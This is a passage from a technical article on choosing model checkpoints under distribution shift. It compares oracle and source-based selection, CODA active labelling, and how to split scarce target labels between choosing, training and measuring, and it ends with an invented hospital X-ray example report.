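Their brain results are also somewhat too high, because the labelled scans used to choose the checkpoint were among the 100 or so used for scoring. If the chosen checkpoint gets all 25 labelled scans right and 80% of the other 75, its score is 85%, although 80% is the better estimate for new patients. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since a specialist needs considerable time for a single brain volume, and 1% of one chest X-ray collection is more than 260 images.

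### Choosing which examples to label

The examples to label need not be random. CODA, the method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, extends the idea of labelling only disagreements to a whole pool of candidates:

1. Take the answer that the candidates jointly favour for each example as a provisional label.
2. Use these provisional labels to estimate how often each candidate confuses each class with every other.
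3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
4. Find the example whose label should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most, and have a person label it.
5. Update the estimates and repeat from step 3.

In tests on 26 tasks, CODA found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. On 12 of the tasks, the 200 candidates were checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms. CODA needed far fewer than 960 labels because it only has to find a model that is nearly the best, not prove that it beats the next one, and because many of the candidates were probably much worse.

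CODA did worse than random labelling on some tasks with unequal classes. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, after 70 labels it had selected a model that gives every sentence the same answer. It had estimated the classes to be more balanced than they were. A developer who expects a severe label shift should therefore be careful with CODA.

A tiny sample can also make a poor option look good. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, guard against this when adapting a pretrained clinical model to a new hospital. They declare a simple default in advance and move away from it only as far as the evidence allows:

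final weights = ρ × (weights suggested by the labelled patients) + (1 − ρ) × (all weight on the default)

The reliability ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the number of patients who have the condition, how often the new combination beats the default across resamples of the patients, and whether it still does so when any one patient with the condition is left out. With 64 labelled patients per task, the method reached an average AUC of 0.701 on six intensive-care tasks, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. The method was developed on these same tasks, so its lead may be overstated.

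Wang and colleagues combine whole adaptation strategies, not checkpoints of one run, but a developer could apply the same caution to checkpoints. The developer would use the checkpoint chosen on source data by default and replace it only if another checkpoint's advantage held up under similar checks.

### Choosing, training or measuring?

Choosing a better checkpoint can raise target accuracy by at most the selection gap G, but training on the target labels can raise it by more because it produces new checkpoints. In the earlier tissue-image example, adding one labelled slide from the target hospital to the training data raised accuracy by 11.9 pp, far more than the 2 pp average gap on images.

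The best direct comparison between validating on a few correct labels and training on them comes from a related problem. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied text models trained on cheap, error-prone labels, with a small set of correct labels available. The training labels differ from the test labels, but the texts come from the same source. With fewer than five correct examples per class, using them for validation worked better. From about 10 per class, training on them usually worked better, although one task of finding names in text needed 400 correctly labelled sentences before it did.

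A developer can also use the same correct labels first to choose a checkpoint and then to train further. Zhu and colleagues did this with a model trained on error-prone labels, and it matched or beat more elaborate methods. They always ran the second phase for 6,000 steps, so they didn't need to set aside labels to decide when to stop. In their separate experiments with training only on correct labels, overfitting to those labels did no harm.

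These thresholds may not hold under distribution shift. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020) compared fine-tuning an image classifier on labelled target examples with adapting it on unlabelled ones. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 labels to catch up with adaptation when it updated the whole network, and about 4,000 when it updated only the last layer. Fine-tuning still improved on the original classifier, but a developer with a few hundred labels might have gained more by using a good unlabelled adaptation method and keeping the labels to check the result. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), cutting the validation set from an average of over 2,500 examples to 100 lowered performance, and this seemed to be mostly because the choice of checkpoint became noisier.

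The first target labels should be used to measure accuracy, because a hospital that uses all of its labels to train a model or choose a checkpoint won't know whether the result is good enough to use. Even a small random sample can reveal a serious failure. If a model with 91% source accuracy gets 60 of 100 target X-rays right, the 95% interval for its target accuracy is about 50% to 70%, and no choice among similar checkpoints is likely to make up the difference. When accuracy is near 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 labels, 3.5 with 500 and 1.8 with 2,000.

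Cross-validation can use the same labels for both choosing and training. Wang and colleagues divide the labelled patients into groups, fit each option without one group, and test it on that group. They then refit the selected options on all of these patients and measure the result on others. The sample used for measuring must also be random. CODA picks examples on which the candidates disagree, so accuracy on them is likely to be lower than on ordinary cases. How to divide a labelling budget among choosing, training and measuring is still an open question, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* acknowledges.

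### What does each accuracy figure mean?

**Source accuracy at the source-chosen checkpoint**, A_S(s), describes performance on more data like the training data. It does not predict accuracy on the target data, even when source accuracy ranks the checkpoints in the same order as target accuracy does.

**Target accuracy at the source-chosen checkpoint**, A_T(s), estimates the accuracy a developer without target labels would get. This holds only if no earlier decision, such as the choice of training method or learning rate, used target labels. It also holds only for targets like the one tested, so a result for one new hospital is weak evidence about the next.

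Target accuracy at the oracle's checkpoint, A_T(o), is the best target accuracy among the run's checkpoints. It estimates deployed accuracy only if the developer has target labels, keeps that checkpoint and measures it on examples that were not used to choose it.

How a checkpoint is selected can decide whether a method is usable. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) tested SHOT, a method that adapts a trained model to each batch of new images as it arrives. On photographs and drawings of everyday objects, the SHOT model selected using target labels (the oracle) reached 60.2%, compared with 57.0% without adaptation. The models selected by the 12 label-free validators all scored below 36%, although the unadapted model was among the candidates. Reporting only the oracle's figure would therefore show a gain of 3 pp, while a user relying on any of these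 validators would have lost at least 21 pp.

### Competing recommendations

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method incomplete until its designers specify how to select a model. They accept oracle results for incomplete methods as a step in research if the paper labels the results as oracle results and states a policy that limits access to the target data, such as their own limit of 20 queries. They also warn against comparing a method tuned with an oracle to baselines tuned without one.

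Garg and colleagues ask only that papers describe their early-stopping criterion. Their own main results use source validation, and their oracle results are in the appendices. Zhu and colleagues also ask for the selection criterion, and for a description of how much the method depends on correctly labelled data.

Ericsson and colleagues want researchers to tune methods with label-free validators instead of the oracle, because tuning on target test labels has made progress look greater than it is. They also split the target data into three parts, for adaptation, validation and final scoring. The leading validators chose better models when they used examples held out from adaptation.

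Keung and colleagues instead recommend always publishing the oracle's accuracy next to the usual result. They use the oracle to select the checkpoint but not the hyperparameters. They argue that this would make published results more consistent, because oracle selection avoids the worst checkpoints. That is plausible, but they don't report how much the oracle's accuracy varies across runs, so they don't show how much more consistent the results would be.

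Publishing the oracle's result also helps show whether a failure came from poor training or poor selection. In the smartphone experiments by Napoli and Borin, one network's result changed from a loss to a gain under the oracle, which the source-chosen results alone would have hidden.

Oracle selection, which picks the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy, favors training methods whose accuracy varies widely between checkpoints, even when accuracy is measured without noise. Suppose two methods both have an average target accuracy of 70% over 50 late checkpoints, but the checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 pp under method A and 3 pp under method B. If these accuracies are independent and normally distributed, the best checkpoint is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 71% for A and 77% for B, so a ranking by oracle accuracy would put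 B ahead by almost 6 pp. But if source accuracy doesn't track this variation, a user who selects a checkpoint by source accuracy gets 70% on average from either method, with more risk under B.

This is an argument against publishing the oracle's figure alone. With both figures, a reader can see that B's higher score comes with a gap of almost 7 pp. The recommendations are mostly compatible, because a paper can use A_T(s) to rank methods, give A_T(o) as a diagnostic, and state the stopping rule and the access to target labels for both. Researchers who repeatedly look at oracle results may still design their next method around that target, which is a good reason to test the final version on a new target.

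### A worked report

In this invented example, a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on its own X-rays, and a second hospital wants to use it. Each patient contributes one X-ray, and all intervals are 95%.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Full run of 50 epochs, then the best source validation accuracy; earliest checkpoint if tied |
| Number of checkpoints | 50, one per epoch |
| Hyperparameters | Chosen on source validation data |
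| Source splits | 20,000 X-rays for training, 2,000 for choosing, 2,000 for reporting |
| Target splits | 1,000 labelled X-rays for the oracle's choice, 2,000 others for reporting |
| Target data used in training | None |
| Source accuracy, source-chosen checkpoint (epoch 38) | 91.0% (89.7% to 92.3%) |
| **Target accuracy, source-chosen checkpoint (epoch 38)** | **78.0% (76.2% to 79.8%)** |
| Target accuracy, oracle's checkpoint (epoch 14) | 81.5% (79.8% to 83.2%) |
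| Selection gap on the 2,000 reporting X-rays | 3.5 pp (2.0 to 5.0 pp) |
| Gap on the 1,000 X-rays used for the oracle's choice | 4.7 pp (biased upwards) |
| Severity, inputs | Separability 0.80 (a classifier identifies the hospital with 90% accuracy) |
| Severity, classes | Pneumonia in 50% of source and 30% of target X-rays |

The interval for the gap comes from a paired comparison of the two checkpoints on the same 2,000 X-rays. The oracle's checkpoint alone is right on 155 of them, and the source-chosen checkpoint alone is right on 85. The gap is therefore 70/2,000 = 3.5 pp. The share of X-rays that exactly one checkpoint gets right, d, is 240/2,000 = 12%, so the standard error is √((0.12 − 0.035²)/2,000), or 0.77 pp. The interval for the gap is well above zero even though the intervals for the two target accuracies overlap slightly, because the checkpoints share most of their mistakes.

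Without target labels, the second hospital should expect about 78% accuracy. The accuracy drop is 13.0 percentage points, of which 3.5 come from the choice of checkpoint and 9.5 would remain even with the oracle checkpoint. If the hospital has the 1,000 labels, it should keep epoch 14 and expect about 81.5%.

The intervals account for the limited number of patients but not for the randomness of training. Another random seed would produce different checkpoints and perhaps a different gap, so a paper about a training method should report these figures for several seeds.
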